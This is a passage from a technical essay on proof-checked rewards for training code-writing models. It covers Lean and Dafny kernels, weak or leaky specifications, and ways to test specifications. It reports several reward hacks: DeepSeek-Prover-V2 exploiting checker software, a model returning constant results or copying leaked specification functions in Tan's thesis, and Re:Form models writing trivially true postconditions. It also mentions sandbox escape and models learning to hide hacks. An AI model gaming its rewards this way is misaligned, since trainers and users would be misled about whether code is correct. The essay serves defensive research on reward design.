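The other is the LCF architecture, named after a family of proof assistants that began in the 1970s. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) traces it to a shortage of memory. Robin Milner's first system, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. For the next system, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proof steps. To prevent cheating, he made "theorem" a protected data type. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) explains that a program can create a value of this type only by applying inference rules to axioms or existing theorems. A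 faulty tactic can therefore fail or waste time, but it cannot create a theorem without a valid derivation.

The LCF architecture leaves no certificate for anyone else to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that produced the theorem. This is a disadvantage for a training reward. A trainer with a stored proof can check it on a clean machine, away from any code the model wrote, but an LCF theorem normally exists only inside the running system that created it.

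Either design reduces the amount of code that an attacker can usefully target. The model can write elaborate tactics or thousands of obscure lemmas, but these affect the verdict only through the steps that the kernel checks. Appel and colleagues cut their entire trusted base to fewer than 2,700 lines, when Java systems of the time required trusting 50,000 to 200,000. De Moura (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++ in his slides *The State of Lean*. That is well below van Doorn's forum guess of 20,000, perhaps because the two counts include different supporting code.

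The more code a proof checker has, the more bugs it is likely to contain. Appel and colleagues mention that early web browsers with Java support had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Lean's kernel would contain about three such bugs and the Z3 solver, with 519,367 lines, about 173. The absolute numbers mean little, because experts examine kernels far more closely than anyone examined those browsers, and many bugs in a solver would never make it accept a false statement. But the difference in size still favours rewards built on Lean over those built on Dafny or Verus, which rely on Z3.

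Because a kernel is small, other people can also write their own. Lean Kernel Arena, a public competition for Lean proof checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel rejected all 97. Nine entries accepted at least one, and the other 27 accepted none, although some of these crashed on or skipped certain proofs.

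De Moura argues that if several independent kernels accept a proof, a bug that affects all of them is very unlikely. The competition results support this only in part. Six of the nine faulty checkers accepted the same invalid proof, so their mistakes are not independent, and only some of the six are close relatives. A trainer who adds a second checker should therefore choose one with a different design and a good record on these tests.

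A proof checker can do well on known invalid proofs and still have unknown bugs. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, points out that soundness bugs are rare and usually lie where the developer never thought to test. To address this, Carneiro writes a second checker and proves parts of it correct. This work has uncovered one soundness bug in Lean's official kernel.

### Where the optimisation pressure goes

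The argument supports a precise conclusion. Suppose the checker $V$ is sound, and the trainer fixes the specification $S$, the definitions it uses and the permitted axioms. Then

$$R_{\text{proof}}(C,P) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; S(C)$$

If a program violates the specification on even one allowed input, no proof $P$ can earn it the reward.

Appel and colleagues show that one extra line can ruin a proof system if it declares an object that counts as a proof of any statement. They therefore let the untrusted party supply the proof but not the axioms or the theorem to be proved. They also require the checker's owner to control every definition that appears in the theorem, directly or indirectly. The untrusted party can safely add definitions that are used only inside the proof, because the checker examines them when it checks the proof.

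In the sorting task, the trainer must therefore supply $\mathrm{Sorted}$ and $\mathrm{Perm}$. If the model could redefine $\mathrm{Perm}$ so that it is always true, a function that always returns the empty list would have a valid proof. A correct kernel would accept it, because the altered statement is true. In *Adversarial inputs*, part of a guide to Lean type checkers, ammkrn warns that someone could make this kind of deceptive change so deep in the file that a human referee is unlikely to look at it. Lean's manual lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases in which users should write the theorem statement in a trusted environment.

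Reinforcement learning still favours any output that scores 1. When false claims earn nothing, it favours outputs that exploit the specification, the software around the proof or whatever the specification leaves out. The three kinds of unit-test trick therefore differ greatly in how well they work against proofs.

A model can no longer pass by storing the expected answers, as the lookup table showed, but it can still interfere with the scorer in a new way. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) is a forum discussion started after Lean users found that the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had exploited a flaw in the software that checked its proofs. Jason Rute explained there that if Lean drops a faulty theorem, the kernel can report no errors in what is left. The software around the kernel had failed to confirm that the theorem was still there, but the kernel itself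 had not accepted a false proof.

Proofs leave the problem of the omitted requirement almost unchanged. $S(C)$ describes only the list that the function returns, so a program that also overwrites the caller's original list can satisfy it, unless the programming language or an extra clause forbids this. A proof could also miss the Java bug if it uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no upper limit, because the midpoint formula is correct for them. The bug appears when a number is too large for the computer's fixed-size integers. Amrollahi and colleagues state that a specification catches the Java bug, but this is true only if the specification models the computer's arithmetic.

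They also argue that the specification is the only realistic target, because bugs in Lean's kernel have been rare. The DeepSeek case suggests that the software around the kernel is a target too, but they are probably right that the specification deserves the most attention. Even the tiny system that Appel and colleagues built has fewer than 2,700 trusted lines, and the specification takes up 1,865 of them. Most of the specification describes how the processor executes instructions, and only 105 lines define what "safe" means.

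Paulson concluded that designing a proof assistant to guard against deliberate misconduct, such as a contractor tampering with the display of formulas to hide gaps in a proof, "smacks of paranoia". That view is reasonable for people who check their own work. In reinforcement learning, however, the trainer rewards every submission that passes the checker, so a model can learn to exploit such a gap even if it has no intention to deceive.

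### Correct programs that earn nothing

The drawback of this protection is that the reward rejects correct programs for which the model cannot supply a proof. Amrollahi and colleagues describe this tradeoff as "sound acceptance, not complete decision". Some true statements have no proof in the chosen logic, but in practice the model usually just fails to find a proof within its budget.

Requiring a proof can reject many correct programs. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 described earlier, the models proved only about one in six of their test-passing programs correct, even with up to 50 attempts per proof. The researchers accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. The low proof rate reflects the limits of these models more than those of the method, because Aristotle, a specialised system, had reached 96.8% on Verina, one of the two task collections, by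 January 2026, according to de Moura's slides.

A unit-test reward can therefore reinforce a wrong program, while a proof-checked reward can penalise a correct one. With the group comparison described in the first section, a correct program without a proof gets a negative advantage whenever another answer in its group succeeds. The model may then learn to avoid good programs that are hard to prove correct, and its code might become simpler, slower or both. For example, it might come to prefer bubble sort to merge sort if it finds bubble sort easier to prove correct. This distorts the model's choice of programs but does not reward it for wrong answers.

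### Rarer hacks that matter more

Making a reward harder to hack might only make the hacks rarer and more serious. GasStationManager argues that current training pipelines give models an incentive to break the proof checker, and that nobody would be notified if they succeeded. A gap in one test suite usually helps with only one task. But in standard logic a single contradiction makes every statement provable, so a model that learned to exploit a soundness bug in the checker could earn the full reward on any task, and its results would look like perfect success.

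Rarity gives less protection than it seems to, because training involves so many attempts. Suppose a model stumbles on an exploit once in 100,000 submissions. In a run with 200,000 checks, the size of Tan's first run, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{200{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

One appearance of an exploit may not be enough for the model to learn it, but it is enough for an update to reinforce it. The same arithmetic that lets rare bugs slip past random tests therefore makes it risky for a trainer to rely on an exploit being obscure.

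Rute answers in the forum discussion that the target can be very small, and that experts can inspect it closely and check the results with other tools. GasStationManager suggests planting statements known to be false among the training tasks, so that an accepted proof of one reveals a flaw in the checker. This is a strong advantage over unit tests, because all tasks share one checker and a single repair protects them all, whereas nobody can plant a similar check for every gap in thousands of separate test suites. GasStationManager also mentions that if the trainer discards every model that gets such a proof accepted, the models that remain may be the ones that avoid the planted statements. Ma and colleagues raise a similar concern, citing evidence that penalising reward hacking can teach models to hide it. They therefore audit the submitted program and proof instead of the model's reasoning,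 and the audit can overrule the verifier.

The best reply to the objection is that how often cheating succeeds matters in itself. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so a model that almost always fails when it tries to cheat has little opportunity to acquire the habit. *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* argues that training which produces reward hacking also makes a model more likely to engage in broader "training-gaming", where it behaves well in training for the sake of the reward or some further goal. Developers already act on a similar view. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* quotes Sara Price of Anthropic, who describes strengthening the training environments as the company's main defence against reward hacks.

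Most of the serious attacks, such as escaping the sandbox or taking over the scorer, are possible whether the scorer runs unit tests or checks proofs. Checking proofs adds the proof checker's kernel as a new target, but it removes a much larger number of easy tricks.

Removing the easy tricks could still have a side effect, because a model that can't hard-code answers might explore further and find ways to attack the scoring software. To measure this, researchers could train one copy of a model on unit tests and another on proofs for the same tasks, then count each copy's attacks on the scorer. This would be a controlled comparison like the one Helff and colleagues ran with their two versions of the train puzzles.

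## Writing a specification that cannot be met cheaply

Without its permutation condition, the sorting specification from the first section accepts a function that always returns the empty list, so the model would receive the full reward for writing a program that does not sort.

People make the same mistake in plain English. The University of Maryland's *Dafny Basics* describes an exam question asking for a program that takes a list and returns a sorted list. One student's program always returned [1, 2, 3], and the instructors had to give it full credit. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* describes an array version, in which the program overwrites the array with the numbers from 1 to $n$.

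Dafny's multiset type, which records how often each element occurs, can express the permutation condition. An example on the Dafny website (2023) defines a permutation as a list with the same multiset as the original.

With both conditions in place, only one output is correct for any list of integers. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, turn this idea into a definition. For an input $x$, let

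$$A_S(x) = \{\, y \mid \mathrm{Post}(x, y) \,\}$$

be the set of outputs that the specification $S$ allows. They then distinguish four cases:

- $S$ is strong if some input satisfies the precondition and $A_S(x)$ has exactly one element for every such input.
- $S$ is weak if $A_S(x)$ has more than one element for some allowed input.
- $S$ is infeasible if $A_S(x)$ is empty for some allowed input.
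- $S$ is vacuous if no input satisfies the precondition.

A strong specification can still be wrong, for example if it requires decreasing order by mistake. A specification that lets a search return any matching position is weak, but it can be exactly what its author wanted. A specification for sorting people's records by age is also weak, because it allows records with equal ages to come out in any order. If that order matters, the author needs to add a clause.

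### Weak postconditions

One of the methods that Silva and colleagues examined calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification was labelled strong in the benchmark it came from, but the only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 can therefore be proved correct, even though the original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

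*SpecRL* (2026) gives a less obvious example, a function that finds the largest number in an array of natural numbers. The postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, so a program could meet it by returning the sum of the elements.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,323 of 3,910 Dafny specifications as weak. That share exaggerates the problem, because most of the specifications come from a benchmark whose makers asked a language model for a strong and a weak version of each one. Of the benchmark's 359 single-method files labelled strong, 252 were in fact weak, which is a fairer figure. In a smaller collection labelled by people, 51 of 218 specifications were weak.

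Many weak specifications are also easy to exploit. In a sample of 431, Silva and colleagues replaced each program's whole body with default values, such as 0 or an empty list. For 68.7% of the specifications, the replacement still passed verification while giving different results from the original. A model in training could find such a program quickly.

### Preconditions that exclude too much

A specification places no requirements on inputs that its precondition excludes. If the precondition for a sorting function is that the input is already in order, a function that returns its input unchanged meets the specification.

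Every program meets a specification whose precondition contradicts itself. For example, a precondition might require the input list to contain at least ten different whole numbers, all between 1 and 5. No such list exists, so the checker will accept any program with any postcondition. Each half of the precondition looks reasonable alone, and in a long specification the halves may be many lines apart.

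A contradictory postcondition has the opposite effect, because no program can satisfy it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) found many examples when they audited *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks with specifications written by people. They judged 80 of the specifications faulty, and the CLEVER team accepted all 80 findings. The most common Lean coding error, found in 15 tasks, was writing "and" instead of "implies". A correct definition of $\mathrm{Sorted}$ requires that if a position has a successor, its element is no larger than the next one. With "and", the definition also requires every position to have a successor, which the last position never has, so no non-empty list counts as sorted.

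A model can neither exploit an impossible task nor learn from it, because all eight answers in a group score 0 and each therefore has an advantage of 0. The models in *WybeCoder* proved that 12 specifications in the Verina collection were unsatisfiable. Two *CLEVER* tasks depended on mathematical conjectures that were still open when Sosso and colleagues audited the tasks.

### Leaked answers

Some specifications contain the program they are supposed to test. One Verina task in *WybeCoder* is to count the array elements below a threshold, and its postcondition includes an expression that counts them. The model copied that expression into the body of its program. The proof was then easy because both sides of the equation were the same.

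A leaked answer harms training because the model earns the full reward for copying a line and learns to look for lines to copy. The copied program usually returns the right result, which is enough for someone who only wants the result, but it also repeats any mistake or inefficiency in the leaked expression.

*CLEVER* tries to prevent leaks with specifications that Lean cannot execute. The sorting conditions, for example, describe a correct result without giving steps for producing it. However, *WybeCoder* points out that such specifications don't always hide the method. *CLEVER* defines the Fibonacci numbers through a relation between $n$ and the result, and a model can easily derive the recursive program from that relation.

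*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses Dafny's ghost functions, which exist only for verification and cannot be called by the compiled program. The model therefore cannot call a leaked function directly, but it can still copy the function's body into its own code. Bursuc and colleagues describe ghost functions as a partial remedy and expect most specifications to reveal something about the solution.

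*WybeCoder* kept the leaky specifications and restricted the programs instead. Solutions had to compute the result in their own loops rather than call a library function to do it, and a language model judged whether they complied. GPT-5's success rate on Verina fell from 75.1% to 51.9% under this rule. According to the paper, leakage also makes other results on Verina hard to interpret, including Aristotle's 96.8%, which the previous section cited as a sign of progress in proof-writing.

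### Wrong definitions

A specification can look right but use a faulty definition. Suppose $\mathrm{Sorted}$ has an off-by-one error and never compares the last two elements. The specification still reads "sorted, and a permutation of the input", but a program that sorts everything except the last element satisfies it. For [3, 1, 2], that program returns [1, 3, 2].

Specifications for programs that change an array in place can have a similar flaw. In a dataset of Dafny programs on Hugging Face, the specification of a bubble sort compares the multiset of the array with `old(...)` of the same multiset, where `old` refers to the values at the start of the call. Without `old`, the clause would compare the finished array with itself and always be true, so a program could meet the specification by filling the array with zeros.

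Checking a proof more thoroughly doesn't reveal a mistake in the specification. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny defined prime numbers in Lean without requiring that a prime be at least 2, then proved that 1 is prime. The proof passed Lean, a second run through Lean's kernel, and a separate checker written in Rust. It was valid because 1 satisfies that definition, so someone has to read the definition to find the mistake.

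Writing a proof often doesn't reveal the fault in a specification either. Sosso and colleagues had three AI agents write programs for the *CLEVER* tasks and prove them correct. Each agent reported a problem in only about half of the faulty specifications, and proved a program correct against most of the others.

### Requirements that the specification omits

The faults so far concern what a function returns. A program can also return the right result and be unacceptable for other reasons.

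Some requirements are easy to state formally. According to Dafny's reference manual, a specification can list what a method may read and write and can require that it terminates. The bubble sort on Hugging Face sorts only one segment of an array, and a separate clause in its specification requires everything outside the segment to stay the same. Without that clause, the method could erase the rest of the array and still meet the specification.

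Even experts leave such clauses out. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified system that keeps copies of the same data on several machines. The system carried out repeated requests only once, but its specification did not require this. Researchers removed the safeguard with a small patch, and the system still passed verification. In a payment service, a bug like that could charge a customer twice.

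The manual's list does not include running time, memory or secrecy. Proving termination does not help much with speed. The simplest recursive program for Fibonacci numbers always stops, but it would take tens of thousands of years to compute the hundredth one at a billion calls per second.

Secrecy is harder to specify because it concerns what an observer can learn. Suppose a function must return "true" exactly when a password is correct. A program that compares characters one by one and stops at the first mismatch meets this specification. But an attacker who measures how long it takes can work out how many characters were right. To rule this out, the specification has to compare two runs, for instance by requiring that any two wrong passwords of the same length take the same number of steps to reject.

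### What happened when Tan trained on faulty specifications

Tan's thesis, completed at MIT in May 2026, shows how these faults affect training. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 Dafny tasks and validated it on another 265. The tasks came from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, who used language models to translate ordinary programming problems into formal specifications.

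A program received a reward of 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. Partial credit explains little of the rise, because at least about 53% of programs must have passed verification at the peak, even if all the others compiled.

Tan then looked at the model's answers to five validation tasks, which the software had logged at every checkpoint. The answers had quickly become short and repetitive. One task was a packing puzzle called Cowbell Packing, whose specification required only a non-negative result. The model's entire program was

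`result := 0;`

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that calculated the answer as $ab - a - b + 1$. The result had to equal that function's value, so the model just called the function.

Five tasks are less than 2% of the validation set, and Tan presents the inspection as a diagnosis, not a complete count. The inspection shows that the model exploited faulty specifications and how, but not how much of the 0.581 came from this. Bursuc and colleagues had checked a random sample of successful solutions to their benchmark in three languages and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Those solutions came from models that had not trained on the benchmark. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, because a model first finds the rewards that are easiest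 to get.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description, and leakage. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks with acceptable ratings, 919 for training and 230 for testing. These included only 196 of the 677 tasks from the collection used in the first run.

Rewards were much lower on the filtered tasks. In a new run with single attempts, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell back to 0.097. Tan takes the lower rewards as evidence of a stricter and more faithful reward, which is plausible. But the remaining tasks were also harder, and the model had to answer in a stricter format, so the lower rewards don't measure how much cheating the filter removed.

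In a final experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model could see the verifier's error messages and try each task up to four times. The share of held-out tasks it verified rose from 5.4% to 31.1% over training. The thesis's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the final reward of the 7-billion-parameter model with one attempt. Learning to repair failed proofs contributed little, since 87 of the 90 verified solutions in the validation logs had succeeded on the first attempt.

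### Why comparing the clauses did not help

Tan's first run already included a check for cheating. It compared the preconditions and postconditions in each submission with the originals and rejected any program that had changed them or switched off verification. The packing and farm programs passed because the model had left their specifications unchanged.

In the notation from the first section, this check establishes that the submitted specification is $\varphi_{\text{given}}$. It cannot detect the fault, which was a difference between $\varphi_{\text{given}}$ and $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$ that existed before training began. Ma and colleagues also require an exact match with the given clauses, so their check has the same limit. Such a check is still necessary, because a model that can alter the specification can weaken it rather than having to find one that is already weak.

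The same limit affects how researchers measure cheating. Tan defines the hack rate as the share of verified programs that altered the specification or used a forbidden command. The program `result := 0` did neither, so it counts as a legitimate success. A model could exploit a weak specification in every task and still have a hack rate of zero.

### A working procedure

The best time to find these faults is before training, while a cheap solution is still only an idea. The following order puts the easiest checks first:

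1. Describe in ordinary language what callers may pass in, what they should get back and what must stay unchanged. Include empty and invalid inputs. When agents in the *CLEVER* audit read a description differently from its author, the disagreement was most often about inputs at the edge of what the function accepts.
2. List the cheapest wrong programs, such as one that returns a constant, an empty list or its own input. Each of them should violate some clause of the finished specification.
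3. Write the precondition, and find a real input that satisfies it. Leave out anything that callers do not guarantee.
4. Write the postcondition in pairs of clauses, as described below.
5. Read every definition that the specification uses, including definitions inside other definitions. Mark helper functions as ghost where the language allows it.
6. State what the program may change, what kind of arithmetic it uses and how much time and memory it may take.

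Pairing clauses is the most useful habit, because a single clause often has a trivial solution that a second clause excludes.

| Task | First clause | Cheap program | Second clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | The output is in order | Return the empty list | The output is a permutation of the input |
| Find the largest natural number in an array | The result is at least as large as every element | Return the sum | The result occurs in the array |
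| Find the first $x$ in an array, or return the array's length if there is none | If the result is a position in the array, $x$ is there | Always return the length | $x$ does not occur before the result |
| Find the fewest rungs to add to a ladder | That many rungs are enough | Return the ladder's height | No smaller number is enough |

The search task comes from Ma and colleagues, whose specification includes both clauses. In the last row, the word "fewest" makes the second clause necessary. Words such as "all", "only", "first" and "shortest" in the English description usually mean that the specification needs a clause of this kind.

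Time limits require more care to specify, because the model writes the program whose steps must be counted. In Dafny, the specification's author can add a counter that exists only for verification and require it to stay below a bound, such as a multiple of $n \log n$ for sorting $n$ elements. But if the model's own code updates the counter, the model can leave updates out. It is safer to hide the elements behind a type whose values the program can compare only by calling a function that the trainer supplies and that adds 1 to the counter. This limits only the number of comparisons, so the program can still be slow in other ways.

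It is often simpler to run the program on large inputs and measure its time and memory. The reward then has a proved part and a tested part. The tested part needs the same protections as any other test, including inputs the model cannot predict.

### Goals that nobody can state formally

A task description can have several reasonable meanings. Sosso and colleagues found 13 *CLEVER* tasks whose English text supported a different reading from the official specification. No checker can determine which reading is right, so the task writer has to choose one and state it in the description. Otherwise, the trainer may penalise a model for a sensible interpretation.

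A slow but trusted program can serve as the specification. The new program must then return the same result on every input. This works even if nobody can describe that result in a formula, but the new program will inherit the old one's bugs. The trainer has to keep the old program out of the executable code and set a time limit, or the model can earn the reward by copying the old program.

Some goals, such as a clear error message or a good summary, have neither a formal definition nor a trusted program to compare against. A trainer could prove that a summarising program stops, leaves other files alone and never returns more than 100 words, but a program that always returns a blank page would meet all three conditions. Tests, a trained judge or a person would still have to assess the summary's quality, and the model can still learn to game that part of the score.

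## Testing the specification, including one the model wrote

A specification can be wrong by rejecting correct programs, which then earn no reward, or by accepting incorrect ones, which then earn the full reward. Careful reading catches some of these faults, and mechanical tests catch others. A trainer can run most of these tests before training starts.

### Where the two faults occur

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, explain the faults with a search task. The input is a sorted array and a number $k$. The program must return the first position of $k$, or −1 if $k$ does not occur. Either fault can affect the precondition or the postcondition, which gives four cases:

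| Fault | Example | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition rejects a valid input | It requires each element to be larger than the one before, which excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | A program that mishandles repeated values can pass |
| Precondition accepts an invalid input | It checks only the array's length, so it allows [3, 2, 3] | A correct binary search fails |
| Postcondition rejects a right output | It does not allow −1 | A correct program fails |
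| Postcondition accepts a wrong output | It allows any position that holds $k$ | A program that returns a later position passes |

A task becomes easier as its precondition becomes stricter. The binary search that Agarwal and colleagues use as an example needs a precondition that the array is sorted, and without it nobody can prove the search correct. If the array is [3, 2, 3] and $k$ is 2, the search returns −1, although 2 is in the middle.

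The terminology is also confusing because "sound" has several meanings. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits no wrong behaviour. In *SpecRL*, a specification is sound if it admits everything the program does, and complete if it admits nothing else. Neither definition is what "sound" means for a proof checker.

### Running the specification on known answers

The most direct test uses input-output pairs known to be right or wrong. For the input [3, 1, 2], the sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject [3, 2, 1], [1, 2] and the empty list. For [5, 5, 1], it should reject [1, 5], but it would wrongly accept that output if its definition of $\mathrm{Perm}$ compared only distinct values.

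A specification is a logical statement, so a computer can't always run it. Agarwal and colleagues first use Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a given pair. If Verus can't prove either, their software translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs that. This works for a condition on every position in an array, which becomes a loop, but not for a condition on every integer.

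This conflicts with the advice to mark helper functions as ghost, since ghost functions cannot run. A trainer can keep a runnable copy for testing, or leave each pair to the verifier, which is slower. On ten sample programs in *SpecRL*, running the tests took about 1 second per program and proving them took 7.7 seconds. The restriction may seldom matter for simple code. *SpecRL* tried to prepare 6,761 Dafny programs for testing and lists only 43 as failing because of ghost code or a condition that could not be compiled.

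Wrong pairs are harder to collect than right ones, because ordinary test suites contain only correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a programming contest site where contestants can try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs, called hacks. Each hack supplies tests for the specification:

- If the site rejected the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too.
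- If the site accepted the input, the precondition should accept it.
- If the attacked program answered correctly, the postcondition should accept that answer.
- If the program answered wrongly, the postcondition should reject the answer.

The resulting benchmark has 581 problems, with an average of about 234 tests each. Specifications written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex passed all the tests for right behaviour on 77% of the problems, but only 58% when the tests for wrong behaviour were included.

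### Mutating outputs and programs

If nobody has collected wrong answers, software can make them. One way is to run a correct program and change its output. Another is to change the program itself, as in MutDafny, a tool that *SpecRL* describes. For program changes, a reliable procedure has four steps:

1. Make one small change to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤ or deleting a line.
2. Run both versions on many inputs, and discard the mutant if their outputs never differ.
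3. Evaluate the specification on an input where they differ, together with the mutant's output.
4. If the specification accepts that output, decide whether the output is a legitimate alternative. If it isn't, the specification is too weak.

Running the mutant gives clearer evidence about the postcondition than trying to prove the mutant correct. The verifier may reject a mutant only because the old loop invariants no longer fit the changed code.

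### Looking for contradictions

A proof tool can also examine the specification without any program. Two statements are worth trying to prove:

$$\forall x \;\; \neg\,\mathrm{Pre}(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists x \;\bigl(\mathrm{Pre}(x) \wedge \forall y \;\; \neg\,\mathrm{Post}(x,y)\bigr)$$

A proof of the left statement shows that the specification is vacuous, so every program passes. A proof of the right statement shows that it is infeasible, so no program passes. Failing to find either proof is only weak evidence that the specification avoids these faults, because the tool may have stopped before finding a proof that exists. A known correct input-output pair that satisfies both conditions is stronger evidence, though it rules out infeasibility only for that one input.

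A related test is to try to prove both a claim and its opposite. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* with logic problems written in English. Models translated the problems into Lean, then tried to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another. In each set of runs, both attempts succeeded on 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from the FOLIO collection. A model acting as judge traced much of this to FOLIO itself, where one problem had the wrong answer and seven had contradictory premises, which can yield both proofs even when translated faithfully.

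### Proving that specification and code determine each other

An ordinary proof establishes that the program's output satisfies the specification. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, add the reverse requirement, that no other output does:

$$\forall x, y \;\; \bigl(\mathrm{Pre}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Post}(x,y) \rightarrow y = C(x)\bigr)$$

Zeng and colleagues' script takes an arbitrary value, assumes that it satisfies the specification, and has Dafny try to prove that it equals the program's result. Their example is a function that returns the larger of two integers $a$ and $b$, with the single postcondition that the result is at least $a$. The proof fails because the specification also allows 5 when the inputs are 1 and 2. They point to a missing clause, that the result must be at least $b$. But 5 also satisfies that clause, so the specification must also require the result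 to be $a$ or $b$.

This test covers every input without needing a list of wrong answers. When Zeng and colleagues applied it to 50 specifications written by experts, they reported nine faulty ones in addition to the five an earlier review had found. At least one of the nine looks like a false alarm. It describes a program that swaps the first and last elements of an array, and its alleged fault is that it doesn't require the array's length to stay the same. Dafny arrays can't change length, so no program could exploit the omission.

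The test also fails specifications that deliberately allow several answers, so it is most useful for tasks with one right answer. A failure is a reason to look at the specification again.

### Comparing two independent specifications

Two people or two models can independently write specifications for the same description. A proof tool then checks whether the specifications allow the same behaviour. If they don't, the useful result is an input-output pair that one accepts and the other rejects. For sorting, a correct definition of $\mathrm{Perm}$ would reject the input [5, 5, 1] with the output [1, 5], while a definition that ignores repetitions would accept it. A person can decide in seconds which is right. The introduction to *Re:Form* proposes a version of this, with one specification derived from the English request and the other from the code.

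Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both writers may have misread the description in the same way, especially if both are copies of one model. Asking a model to judge a single specification has a similar weakness. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that Agarwal and colleagues' tests had shown to be wrong.

### Re:Form and the reward for weak specifications

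These tests are easier to use when the trainer fixes the specification before training than when the model writes it and earns a reward if the code verifies against it. In the second case, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write the postcondition "true", which holds for every program and so requires nothing of the code.

*Re:Form* trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to take Dafny programs without annotations and add a specification and the loop invariants needed to prove it. The models first learned from 3,000 examples and then trained by reinforcement learning on another 4,500. The basic reward gave credit for valid syntax and for passing the verifier.

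With this reward, models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add trivially true ones. One program's postconditions included $-1.111 = -1.111$ and $500 \le 5000$. Another program had a postcondition requiring every output element to be a number "or true", which always holds.

To counter this, the researchers compared each specification with a reference and gave extra credit if it was at least as strong. The comparison has two parts:

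$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{\text{new}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \rightarrow \bigl(\mathrm{Post}_{\text{new}} \rightarrow \mathrm{Post}_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

The new precondition must allow every input that the reference allows. On those inputs, the new postcondition must guarantee at least as much as the reference does. The results for the largest model, on 512 programs kept out of training, were:

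| Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, basic reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, with the comparison | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The basic reward raised the verification rate by 30 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 3. Among the specifications that verified, the strong share fell from about 54% to 40%. The comparison reward lowered the verification rate somewhat but brought the strong share of verified specifications to about 64%, so anyone who looked only at the verification rate would have chosen the worse reward.

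The comparison reward still has three weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications, and a model earns full credit for matching a weak one. The reward is also all or nothing, so a model gains nothing by improving on the reference. Finally, the reference describes what the existing program does, including its bugs, rather than what its author intended.

One of *Re:Form*'s own success stories has a gap. The program looks for a princess, marked "p", in a square grid. The model trained on the basic reward promised only that both coordinates lie between −1 and the grid's size. The model trained with the comparison wrote two clauses, which *Re:Form* presents as strictly stronger than the reference:

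- If both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no princess.
- If neither coordinate is −1, the princess is at that position.

Neither clause applies if exactly one coordinate is −1, so the specification accepts (−1, 0) for any grid. The reference specification requires the princess's actual position, so the new one is not stronger under the formal definition. *Re:Form* inserts the comparison into the original program before verifying it. The gap may have gone unnoticed because of this, if Dafny then checks only outputs that the program can return.

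### SpecRL and the reward for rejecting wrong outputs

*SpecRL* (2026) replaces the reference with tests. Before training, a language model proposes inputs for each program, and the program runs on them to produce the actual outputs. The language model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. For the function that finds the largest element of an array and returns −1 if the array is empty, the tests include:

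| Input | Actual output | Wrong output | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | The sum |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | An arbitrary large number |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | An element that is not the largest |
| empty array | −1 | 99 | A careless answer for the empty case |

A specification rejects one of the four wrong outputs if it excludes empty arrays and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. It rejects three if it instead allows empty arrays and requires the result for any other array to be one of its elements. To reject all four, it would also have to require a result of −1 for the empty array.

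The reward adds up in stages. A submission earns 0.05 for containing readable Dafny code, 0.15 more if it compiles and 0.30 more if it verifies. A verified submission then earns up to 0.50 according to the share of wrong outputs it rejects:

$$r = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.50 \times \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{wrong outputs tested}}$$

A verified specification that rejects six out of ten therefore scores 0.8. Submissions that change the program, assume what they should prove, or contain an empty clause such as "ensures true" score 0.

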